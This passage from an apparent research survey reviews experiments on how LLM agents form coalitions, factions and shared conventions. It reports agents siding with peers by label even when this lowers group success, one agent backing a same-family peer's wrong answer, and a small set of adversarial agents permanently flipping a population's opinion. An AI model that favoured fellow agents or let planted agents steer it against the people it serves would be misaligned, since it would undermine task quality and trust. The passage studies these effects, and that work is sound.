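Under a different sharing rule, the assumed cost would determine whether agents 1 and 2 team up. If each received the pair's full value, as when a whole team gets credit for a right answer, they would gain by teaming up if the cost factor, set here at 0.15, were below about 0.08. So a designer who uses such a model to predict coalitions largely determines the prediction by choosing the cost and the sharing rule.

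### What the 2,400 episodes measured

Guo and colleagues ran the game with six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each episode the agents saw a question and could change groups, one agent per round, until nobody wanted to move or 30 rounds had passed. There were six conditions with 400 episodes each. Three of them differed in how the prompt asked an agent for its preference:

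| Prompt | Stable outcomes | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

The paper's own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, has the agent consider the members' skills, the gaps between them, the expected performance and the coordination overhead before stating a preference. Assigning agents to groups at random produced stable outcomes 28.3% of the time.

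To decide whether an outcome was stable, the researchers asked each agent three times whether it would prefer another group and took the majority answer. The percentages therefore measure the agents' stated preferences. Under the formula, each of the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any pair, yet the average coalition had 2.1 members. The agents were often content to stay in groups even though the formula gave them more for leaving. One likely cause is that the prompt asks each agent to assess the coordination cost itself.

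An agent's preferences are approximately rational, with error $\varepsilon$, if it reliably picks the better of two coalitions whenever their shares differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Guo and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. Their theorem that a stable partition exists requires $\varepsilon$ to be less than half the smallest gap between two different shares. They put that gap at about 0.08 and acknowledge that the models fail the condition, since their errors are more than three times too large. The published scores imply an even smaller gap, because the first GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude agents.

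For realistic agents, the paper instead offers a lower bound based on consistency:

$$\Pr[\text{stable}]\ \ge\ p^{K_{\text{eff}}}\;p_{\text{easy}}^{\,K_n-K_{\text{eff}}}\;\gamma$$

The agents make $K_n$ comparisons, of which $K_{\text{eff}}$ are close calls. An agent repeats its answer with probability $p$ on a close call and $p_{\text{easy}}$ on the others, and consistent agents reach a stable partition with probability $\gamma$. With five close calls and ten easy ones, the lower bound on the probability of a stable partition is $0.86^5\times0.98^{10}\times0.90\approx0.35$. The value $\gamma=0.90$ came from the experiment. The theory guarantees only 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 0.14. The observed rate of 73.2% exceeds both bounds, as would any rate above 35%.

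Guo and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than optimality. Their data can't show this, because the prompts that made agents more consistent also made them better at ranking coalitions, with a correlation above 0.99 across five conditions. Consistency and stability are also partly linked by design, since both are measured by asking agents the same kind of question repeatedly. The idea is still relevant to ideology, because an agent that always preferred its own kind would be perfectly consistent and would help make a coalition stable, however poorly that coalition performed.

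The stability of single-model groups ranged from 62.3% for Llama to 81.2% for Claude. Mixed groups were stable in 73.2% of episodes but answered more questions correctly than any single-model group. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent, but did not test any. The main figures are also in some doubt, because *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same 73.2% and 58.4% for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, whereas Guo and colleagues used six. Two different set-ups are unlikely to give identical rates, so an independent replication would be more useful than further theory.

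### Agents tuned to party positions

The agents in that game differ in skill but have no opinions to defend. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained agents to hold party positions and had them negotiate a government programme. They produced questions from each Flemish party's 2019 manifesto, each with a partisan answer and a neutral or opposing one, then trained a version of the model Gemma 3 to prefer the partisan answer. During the talks, each agent also retrieved passages from its manifesto that limited what it could concede.

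Three agents represented the parties that formed the Flemish government in 2019: N-VA (the largest), CD&V (centrist) and Open Vld (liberal). Van Mulders and colleagues fixed these partners in advance, so the agents bargained over policy but did not choose whom to govern with. A fourth role, the formateur, drafted the agreement over four rounds on each of 22 topics. It used N-VA's tuned model, with instructions to act as a neutral broker, and received each party's Banzhaf index, a measure of how often a party's votes turn a losing combination into a winning one.

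A separate language model traced each item in the final agreement to its source. A party scored three points for a manifesto item that survived intact, two for one that was weakened and one for a share in a compromise. Over three runs, N-VA had 40.0% of the influence with 50.0% of the coalition's seats, CD&V had 31.8% with 27.1%, and Open Vld had 28.2% with 22.9%. No two of these parties had a majority in parliament, so any one of them could bring down the government by leaving. If only that power had counted, each would have had a third of the influence. Each party's actual influence fell between a third and its share of the seats.

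N-VA's lead may come as much from the drafting as from its size, because the formateur ran on N-VA's model. In early tests, an untuned formateur favoured moderate parties even though it had the same power indices. The paper leaves other formateurs to future work.

About 46% of the items matched the real 2019 agreement at least in part, but only 9.9% matched fully. Of the items that came intact from a manifesto, 47% were missing from the real agreement, compared with 75% of those the agents invented during the talks. No human experts checked how the items were classified. The study did not compare the tuned agents with untuned ones, so it does not show how much the training contributed. The results suggest that agents with built-in positions can reach an agreement that keeps many of them.

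### Voting blocs in NomicLaw

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave their agents no ideology and let them choose whom to support. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law to deal with a dilemma about AI governance, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and tied proposals earned 5 points each. The researchers compared groups of ten agents, each running a different open model, with groups of five agents all running the same model.

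In this study, a bloc is the set of agents on the winning side of a vote. From one round to the next, agents moved into or out of the winning bloc 39% of the time in mixed groups and 36% of the time in same-model groups. In both kinds of group, after an agent first joined the winning bloc, it was on the winning side in a little over half of the remaining rounds. Because membership changed this often, the coalitions look more like reactions to the latest proposals than lasting allegiances.

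Other differences were larger. Agents returned a vote to an earlier supporter 45% of the time in same-model groups and 16% in mixed ones. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity reduces tit-for-tat voting, but group size explains some, though probably not all, of the gap. An agent voting at random would return a given vote about one time in five in a group of five, and one time in ten in a group of ten. Group size fully explains the "denser" voting network that they report for same-model groups. If everyone casts one vote, the share of possible links in use is $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten, matching the reported values.

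The points don't explain the votes well. An agent earned nothing for supporting another agent's winning proposal. If all ten agents had voted for themselves, each would have scored 5 points, whereas a round with a winner gave them an average of 1. Yet in mixed groups, agents voted for themselves between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. They may have been judging the proposals on their merits, or their training may have made them agreeable. One could test whether shared views held the blocs together by checking whether the same models vote together on all four dilemmas, since their memories were wiped between runs.

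### Conspirators in the Junior High Game

Agents can also form a coalition to harm the rest of the population. Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, studied such groups in the Junior High Game, whose ten players start with a popularity of 100. In every round, each player can keep some of its tokens for defence, give some to other players to raise their popularity, and use some to attack others and steal their popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect.

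Two of the players are conspirators who share no views beyond a fixed rule that their programmers wrote. They keep all their tokens in the first round, which lets them recognise each other without a message, and then both attack the weakest player outside their pair. If the other eight fail to coordinate, two conspirators are enough to dominate the game.

The other eight are not LLM agents either. They follow numerical settings that Kretchmer and Crandall evolved over 200 generations, selecting for high popularity. The researchers varied whether these agents could feel fear of a threatening group (a score based on its aggression, size and growth), whether they could chat, and whom they trained with. Training partners had the largest effect. The table gives averages over 100 games for agents with neither fear nor chat.

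| Training partners | Final popularity with conspirators | Conspirators eliminated | Final popularity without conspirators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 81 | 95.6% | 123 |
| Half identical, half random | 136 | 96.1% | 240 |
| All identical | 149 | 93.4% | 283 |

All three kinds of training eliminated nearly all the conspirators, but they harmed the other agents to different degrees. Agents trained with random partners kept about 80% of their tokens, which denied tokens to the conspirators but also made everyone else poorer. Agents trained with identical partners kept 44% and gave most of the rest to one another. Chat raised their final popularity further, from 149 to 181, while fear alone made no significant difference.

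Kretchmer and Crandall present this as a benefit of learning among like-minded peers and connect it to homophily. However, the agents did not choose their peers, and "like-minded" here means having identical settings. An agent that evolves among copies of itself gains little by exploiting them, so evolution favours generosity.

The evolved agents also played games without conspirators, with agents tuned to imitate human players. Some of these games went well for everyone. In others, several of the human-like agents grew powerful and then eliminated the evolved agents and some of the other human-like agents, although nobody had programmed them to conspire.

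### Can payoffs explain a coalition held together by ideology?

In theory, shared views can always make a coalition stable if its members value them enough. Suppose each agent in the three-agent example from Guo and colleagues gets a bonus for being with an agent that shares its views. Agents 1 and 2 each lose about 0.2 by working as a pair instead of alone, so if they agree with each other and the bonus exceeds 0.21, the pair becomes stable. But a researcher could choose a bonus to fit any coalition she observed, so the bonus explains nothing unless she measures it separately.

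A researcher could test what holds a coalition together by finding how much larger a payoff an agent must be offered before it leaves its allies. If it leaves for a slightly larger payoff, the payoff was holding the group together. If it turns down a much larger one, something else was keeping it there, though that might be loyalty to a label or a failure to understand the offer. To test for shared views, the researcher could change an ally's stated opinions while keeping its skills and the payoffs the same. Where LLM agents form groups without any payoff for doing so, the researcher would have to look for another explanation from the start.

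The party agents in *Digital Pantheon* would suit this kind of experiment if they could choose their partners. For instance, the N-VA agent could choose between governing with a party whose positions are close to its manifesto and governing with a more distant party that offers more ministries. The number of extra ministries needed before the agent chose the distant party would roughly measure how much weight it gives to shared positions.

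## Experiments on which peers agents choose

In most of the experiments below, agents gain nothing by choosing one peer over another, so payoffs can't explain the groups they form. An agent usually sees only a few words describing each peer, and experimenters can change that description without changing the model behind it. If agents then group by description, they may prefer peers like themselves, or they may be relying on the description because the prompt contains little other information.

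### Choosing contacts from a list of strangers

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had language models build social networks one member at a time, starting with four who are all connected to each other. For each newcomer, the program draws 10 or 50 existing members at random. The prompt gives the newcomer's attribute, such as "liberal", and each drawn member's attribute and number of connections. The model then picks a fixed number of contacts. Each choice is a separate call to the model, so the agents have no memory. They also never exchange messages, so any clustering must come from how they choose peers.

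The researchers collected more than a million choices from four models that are now well behind the frontier. When the prompt gave only each member's number of connections, all four mostly picked the best-connected members on the list. This preference is stronger than in preferential attachment, the standard model of network growth, where a member with twice as many links is only twice as likely to gain the next one.

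The researchers then added one attribute at a time, each with two possible values. These networks had 350 members, and each newcomer chose three contacts from a list of 50. The table shows how strongly links followed each attribute, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (every link joins members with the same value). If the two groups are equal in size and equally well connected, a score of 0.96 means 98% of links join members of the same group.

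| Attribute | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Religious practice | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Ethnicity | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Social class | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Education | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
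| Gender | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Politics had the strongest effect in every model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call politics and religion the two most divisive attributes, and conclude that the models give more weight to shared values than to shared demographic traits. The table supports this only for politics. Age has a higher average than religion, and the researchers report no significant difference among religion, age, ethnicity and class.

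An eighth attribute, whether a member's interests were "active" or "passive", gave scores from −0.32 for Claude to 0.28 for Gemini, so the models were not simply matching identical words in the prompt. The researchers dropped this attribute as ambiguous. If every newcomer, whatever its own type, had chosen only active members, the score would have been about −0.33, close to Claude's. Claude's choices therefore look more like a shared preference for one type of member than like homophily.

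Choices by gender were a mixture of the two. Links from women to women made up about 45% of the total, and links from men to men about 25%. If half the newcomers were women, then women chose women about 90% of the time, and men chose women and men about equally often. In the networks where the researchers compared link counts by gender, women averaged 7.4 links and men 4.5. Newcomers without a degree also chose graduates more often than graduates chose them.

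Mehdizadeh and Hilbert argue that their test is demanding because a list of 50 makes the popular members easy to spot, so homophily has to compete with popularity. But if about 25 of the 50 share the newcomer's attribute, the newcomer can easily find three well-connected members who are similar to it. A harder test would make similar members scarce or unpopular, and would show how many connections an agent gives up to choose them.

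### Factions around visible labels

Del Giudice and colleagues let agents talk to one another and choose again in every round. Besides the leader election described earlier, they ran a game called Exclusion, in which each agent names one other agent to remove each round. A removal requires about two-thirds of the votes, and the group wins if it shrinks to a set size before the deadline. Groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models. Some groups had the same number of agents from each family, and others had more from one family than from any other. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

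In the unlabeled condition, agents saw only one another's numbers. In the labeled condition, each agent's prompt listed the model families of the agent and its peers. In the mislabeled condition, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one. They then repeated the last two conditions with colours such as teal and coral in place of the family names.

The agents mostly repeated what the prompt told them about themselves. When asked which model family they belonged to, agents whose prompt had no label named the right one in 35% of answers. Agents given a false label gave that label in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

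The researchers measured factions by comparing the labels agents saw with the communities in each run's record of contacts and votes. A score near 0 means the labels and communities are unrelated, and 1 means they match exactly. The ranges below cover all three group sizes, with equal and unequal families. The first row uses the agents' true families in place of labels, because those agents saw none.

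| What agents saw | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. When the names were shuffled, the communities matched the announced families and mostly did not match the real ones, except in the two experiments with nine agents in families of four, three and two. In those experiments, the announced and real families overlap because giving every agent a false name while keeping the group sizes forces all the members of one real family to share a label. Factions still appeared when the researchers removed the Gemma models, although most scores were lower.

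Groups with true family names took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, while their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The drop in success varied widely between tasks, as these rates show. The last two rows come from a third task, in which the group elects an agent to answer a difficult science question.

| Task | Agents | No labels | True names | Shuffled names |
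|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 72% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 62% |

The fall from 96% to 81% matches the average of the first five rows. That average leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, which almost no group could win even without labels. With that row included, average success falls from 81% without labels to 67% with them. The 55% increase in tokens, though, appears to include that row.

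Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from the agents and recording them only in the program that coordinates the agents. Their unlabeled runs suggest that this would work, because no message in those runs named a family. Agents could in principle recognise members of their own family by their writing, and each model did predict its own family's messages slightly better than those of other families. But this was just as true in the unlabeled runs, where no factions formed. The agents all used fairly small open-weight models, so the approach still needs testing on larger ones.

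### In-group preference or a point to coordinate on?

Del Giudice and colleagues relate their factions to psychology experiments in which people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In the classic versions, people divide rewards between others without having to agree on anything, whereas the agents in these games have to agree on a candidate when no candidate is better than another. The agents may therefore be using the labels as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to choose it.

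The transcripts give some support to this reading. In the first round of one Exclusion game, an agent labeled Nemotron used the label as a starting point, reasoning that it did not yet know the others' strategies, so "we can try to coordinate removal with other Nemotron agents". The results with colour labels help less in choosing between the two readings. Colours produced stronger factions than family names in Exclusion, which shows that factions can form without the reputation of a model family. But people also form preferences around arbitrary groups, so both readings can explain the colour results.

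The rules of Exclusion also make the labels an unusually convenient way to choose allies. The researchers set the winning size equal to the smallest family, so twelve agents in four families of three win when three remain, and an obvious plan is to keep one family and remove the rest. According to the prompt, "you" win if few enough agents remain, but it is unclear whether an agent that has already left shares the win. An agent that wants to be safe therefore has a reason to look for allies, and in this example its family has exactly as many members as can remain. The researchers describe the games as having no stakes for any family. This is true of how they score a run, but an agent could reasonably infer from the prompt that it has a stake in who remains.

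The leader election has a similar weakness. Its prompt explains that the leader will speak to humans for the group, and asks each agent to judge who should "represent" it. That wording encourages agents to consider which peers they have something in common with. In the twelve-agent elections with true names, about 60% of messages mentioned a family.

Agents took longer to elect a leader and failed more often when labels were available, which counts against the reading that labels were only a means of coordination. A leader needs nine votes out of twelve, more than any family of three or four can supply. The agents' numbers were visible in every condition, and unlabeled groups of twelve elected someone in 99% of runs after about seven rounds. The coordination reading could still hold if each label points its holders to a different candidate, leaving the group with several competing focal points.

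That reply is weaker when the families are unequal. In the unequal groups of 25, one family had nine agents and the others had three to six each. Agents who only wanted to agree could have joined the largest family, which would have weakened the factions. Faction scores were lower in unequal groups than in equal ones in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, but most of the differences were small. The harm from labels did not differ significantly either. These results are the study's best evidence that the agents were doing more than looking for a convenient way to agree.

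The factions persisted on the science questions, which have right answers, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 for true names and no more than 0.05 without labels. The agents still had a coordination problem there, because they had to elect someone and several of them might hold the right answer. In one case, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, saying that Qwen models are "usually reliable". In the next round it adopted the wrong answer, and the group later elected the agent it had backed. This looks more like a mistaken judgement of quality than loyalty. Colour labels would have removed that motive, but the researchers report results for them only in the two games.

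A cleaner test would show an agent its peers' labels but give it no label of its own. The agent could still use the labels to coordinate, but it would have no in-group to prefer. Another test would copy the psychology experiments and ask agents to divide points between two peers, with no vote to win. Earlier work on language models offers some support for a real in-group bias. Del Giudice and colleagues cite one study that found social identity biases in many models and another that found bias between groups when agents received explicit us-versus-them cues, which are much stronger than a name after an agent's number.

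### Choosing contacts while arguing about politics

Agents' attributes never change in the experiments above. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), Piao, Lu and colleagues let agents change both their opinions and their contacts, as Holme and Newman's model does. In each main simulation, 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussed either party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. Opinions ran from left to right on a five-point scale, and 40% of agents started neutral.

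In each round, an agent first writes down reasons for its opinion. It then keeps its current partner or drops it, and the program replaces a dropped partner at random. The agent cannot search the population for allies. It writes a message to persuade its partner, and agents update their opinions after reading their contacts' messages.

The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% for party allegiance, 0.4% for gun control and 5.1% for abortion, with more agents ending up on the left than on the right. To find out why, the researchers paired agents that already agreed. Some right-leaning agents moved to the left after talking to each other, but no left-leaning agents moved to the right. Neither agent in a pair was arguing for the other side, so the lean must have come from the model.

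The researchers then told agents to check that their statements matched their current opinion, and to rewrite them until they did. The population still split, but the two camps were now roughly equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that the polarization comes from interaction, not from the model's political bias. However, the check also makes agents less likely to change their opinions, because they discard text that departs from the view they already hold. The check can't be the only cause of the split, since the population also split without it, but the roughly equal camps formed among agents that had been told to be consistent.

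Over time, the share of interactions within the same camp rose by 157% to 383%, reaching 48.5% to 88.3% depending on the issue. Part of that rise would occur even if agents had no preference for their own camp. Random contact would put 18% of interactions within a camp when 40% of agents are neutral and the rest are evenly divided, and 50% when no neutral agents are left and the two camps are equal. The rarity of contact with opponents is a better sign of sorting. Random contact between equal camps would make same-camp and opposing contacts equally common, but in the analysis of how contacts affected opinions, 55% to 82% were within a camp and only 7% to 10% were with opponents.

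That sorting could still come from either selection or influence. To test this, the researchers replaced the agents' self-built network with a random or fixed one, and a single camp then dominated the whole population. This fits Holme and Newman's result for agents that only copy their neighbours. The agents' choice of contacts therefore seems to have prevented either camp from taking over.

But once the population had split, changing which agents met did little to reverse the split. Restricting agents to messages from moderate opponents shifted opinions by about 2%. Telling agents to be open to persuasion reduced polarization by 11.8%, and neutral messages from influential agents reduced it by 8.8%. In separate runs, assigning more agents a trait such as confirmation bias increased polarization. A line in the prompt can therefore strengthen or weaken part of what looks like a social process.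 Piao and colleagues report comparable results with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models, all of which are now old.

### Agents that earn rewards for forming ties

In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) instead gave agents reasons to socialise. A planning agent uses real online discussions to build each persona, including its stance on the topic and its communication style. The agents begin with no ties. In every round they can post, comment, send a private message or do nothing. They then vote on public content and adjust the strength of their relationships.

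Each agent has a task based on why people use social media, such as seeking information or presenting themselves well, and earns a matching reward. The reward for social interaction is

$$R_t(u)=(1-\beta)\,\frac{\text{sent}_t(u)}{N}+\beta\,\frac{\text{received}_t(u)}{D_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions each agent takes per round, $D_t$ is the total number of comments and private messages in round $t$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between sending and receiving them. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and an agent uses three of its four actions to contact others, while receiving two of the round's 20 direct messages and comments. It earns $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.1=0.425$. If it contacts nobody but receives the same two, it earns only 0.05.

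The model's parameters stay fixed, and the agent adapts by considering its reward from the last round when it plans. In some runs, a "coach" also gives it a tip. Schneider and colleagues report that coached agents develop stable patterns of interaction and that the resulting networks resemble real online communities.

The agents formed ties while being rewarded for contact, so their sociability is not evidence of a preference. Another reward is for answering private messages, so any reciprocity it produces is unsurprising too. But the social interaction reward is the same whoever the partner is. If agents with that reward still clustered by their stance on the topic, the reward would not explain it, and the cause would have to be the personas, the model or the agents' history together.

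### Which choices reflect a stable preference?

A stable preference should survive changes in the wording of the prompt, appear in different tasks and persist when acting on it puts the agent at a disadvantage. In the network-building experiment, the strongest candidate is the preference for politically similar contacts, because all four models chose them almost every time. But in the comparison with human participants described earlier, LLMs were less drawn to like-minded peers than people were. The score of 0.96 is therefore probably due in large part to the prompt, which gave popularity as the only other information. Piao and colleagues also note that earlier LLM-generated networks differed from human ones in political homophily.

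Del Giudice and colleagues provide better evidence of factions that persist despite harm, since agents kept to them while their groups failed more often. These factions also appeared in three tasks and in groups with different mixes of models. Agents seem consistently ready to side with peers who share a visible label. The experiments show no comparable loyalty from a model to peers from its own family, and one measure suggests the opposite. In Exclusion with true names, GPT-OSS agents were no more inclined to adopt the votes of their own family than those of others, but with shuffled names they leaned towards peers with the same false label.

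None of these experiments tests whether such a preference would persist without the prompt that triggered it. Del Giudice and colleagues could test this by removing the labels halfway through a game and replacing the agents' numbers and any family names in their stored messages. If the factions dissolved, they depended on information in the prompt. But if agents still recognized their former allies by what they said, the group would have developed a bond that no longer depended on that information.

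## Experiments on how a population of agents comes to agree

In the experiments below, a program decides whose views each agent sees, so agents can't seek out peers who already agree with them. Any agreement must therefore come from social influence or from the backbone model's existing preferences. The experiments differ mainly in how much each agent sees, which may be one partner at a time, the whole population, or its neighbours in a network.

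### Conventions in the naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group settles on a shared word with nobody in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents running the same language model play it. At each step, two randomly drawn agents each picked one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt showed its last five rounds and its score over them but did not mention a population, so no agent had a reason to aim for agreement across the group.

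Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds of play by the whole population, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that chose from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, and which letters these were differed between models. Individual preference explains part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A in their first round, and the population then agreed on A. But in the main experiment, which used ten letters, populations of Claude and Llama 2 agents favoured particular letters even though the agents showed no significant preference in their first round.

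To find the source, the researchers cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent does after each possible history. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After one round, it nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and abandoned one that had not, and it still chose M 48.7% of the time overall. A preference for M appeared in the third round. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56.3%. Agents then had more successful rounds with M, which led them to choose it more.

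Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased when its members are not. Their agents are unbiased on the first move, but a tester could find the preference for M in a single agent by giving it an invented history of two failures. A test with an empty history would miss it.

The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by taking a population that had long agreed on one letter and adding committed agents that always used the other. A letter that tended to win from a fresh start took more committed agents to dislodge than one that tended to lose. The share needed ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 case, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% in one Llama 2 case. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The 2% figure probably reflects a fragile convention more than a persuasive minority, since Llama 3.1 populations that started on their weaker letter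 abandoned it without any committed agents.

### Did the agents work out the convention or remember it?

Language models are trained on text about coordination games, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing published findings. They described the game to 14 models and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that play would converge on a single answer.

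Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code shortens an agent's list of words after a match, which would make later matches more likely whatever the model does. But in the set-up Ashery and colleagues describe, the prompt gives every agent the full list each time.

The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, and that the favoured letters vary between models, which shared training data can't easily explain. The second point is stronger, because knowing about coordination games would lead an agent to repeat a winning letter but would give it no reason to prefer M to Q after two failures. The data leakage objection still weakens the claim that LLM populations invent norms in the way people do. It matters less to someone running agents, because agents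 that learned about conventions from training data can still reach agreement.

### Conformity against a model's own lean

Letters have no content, so agreement on one is little evidence of shared attitudes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, instead tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political. In the main experiments, 50 agents running on the same model each hold one of the two opinions. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. Agents keep no memory, give no reasons and do not see their own current opinion. The names on the list are random strings that change at every step, so no agent can acquire a reputation.

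The researchers track the collective opinion $m$, which is the number of agents holding opinion A minus the number holding B, divided by the population size. It ranges from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A.

One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, populations of Gemma 3 27B consistently settled on self-identification. When only 10 of the 50 agents started with that view, some runs ended on self-identification and others on biological sex. When only five did, almost every run ended on biological sex. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, a stable state in which a population holds the position opposite to the one it reaches from an even split. It did not occur when Gemma agents chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, or when Llama 3.1 8B agents chose between the two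 gender positions.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent chooses A at each value of $m$. For almost all models and pairs, one S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

The number $\beta$ measures conformity. At $\beta=0$ an agent answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows it follows the majority more reliably. The number $h$ measures the model's lean, with positive values favouring A. An agent is undecided when $m=-h$, so a lean of 0.1 towards A exactly cancels a 55% majority for B.

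For $\beta=2$, the curve gives these chances of choosing A:

| Others who hold A | Lean of 0.1 | Lean of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

Opinion A spreads whenever agents choose it more often than its current share. With a lean of 0.3, they do so at every share short of near-total agreement, so the population always ends up with A. With a lean of 0.1, A declines once its share falls below about 40%. At a share of 20%, for example, agents choose A only 12% of the time, so a population that starts there moves towards B and stays there, even though every agent leans towards A.

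### The boundary of the trapped region

The drift stops when the average answer equals the average opinion on display:

$$m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet. With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, it has three solutions, at about −0.93, −0.20 and 0.97. The population can settle at either of the outer two, and the middle one is the tipping point between them. At −0.93, about 48 of 50 agents hold the opinion opposite to the model's bias.

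A stronger lean moves the two lower solutions towards each other until they merge and disappear. At that moment, a graph of the right-hand side just touches the line for $m$, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the right-hand side is $\beta(1-\tanh^2[\beta(m+h)])$, which equals $\beta(1-m^2)$ at any solution. Setting this to 1 gives $m=-s$, with

$$s=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

Putting $m=-s$ back into the equation gives $\operatorname{artanh}(s)=\beta(s-h)$, so the largest lean that still allows a misaligned state is

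$$h_c=s-\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(s)}{\beta}$$

For $\beta=2$, $s$ is about 0.71 and $h_c$ about 0.27, so an opposed state is stable at a lean of 0.1 but not at 0.3. Stronger conformity allows opposed states to persist under larger leans, with $h_c$ rising from about 0.14 at $\beta=1.5$ to about 0.43 at $\beta=3$. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, no opposed state can last.

By this criterion, the trapped region contains more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers tested the boundary on 20 random pairs per model, starting with about 95% of agents on the side the model leans against. The formula correctly separated the pairs whose populations stayed on that side from those whose populations returned.

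The percentages measure how often an opposed majority would last if something created it, not how often one arises. In the experiments described here, the researchers created the majority themselves, by choosing a lopsided start or adding stubborn agents, whereas Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, a news report on this work, describes populations often falling into such states because early interactions created a false majority. The trapped region also includes pairs on which a model has almost no lean. Populations are easiest to push either way on these pairs, but they have hardly any position of their own to give up. Some pairs also nearly repeat each other, including two about euthanasia, so the percentages depend on which pairs the researchers chose.

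### How many stubborn agents does it take?

De Marzo and colleagues say that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a population permanently. In the case they illustrate, they added 35 stubborn agents, all supporting biological sex classification, to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The stubborn agents made up 41% of the total. The ordinary agents changed sides and kept their new position after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

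The gender pair may require fewer than 35 stubborn agents. In a separate experiment, the researchers gradually replaced stubborn agents on one side with stubborn agents on the other, then reversed the process. They never used more than 30 at once, and the population still switched sides. It switched at different points in the two directions, which physicists call hysteresis. With the same number of stubborn agents, the population could therefore hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it before. The agents don't remember that influence, but its effects persist in the list of current opinions that every agent sees.

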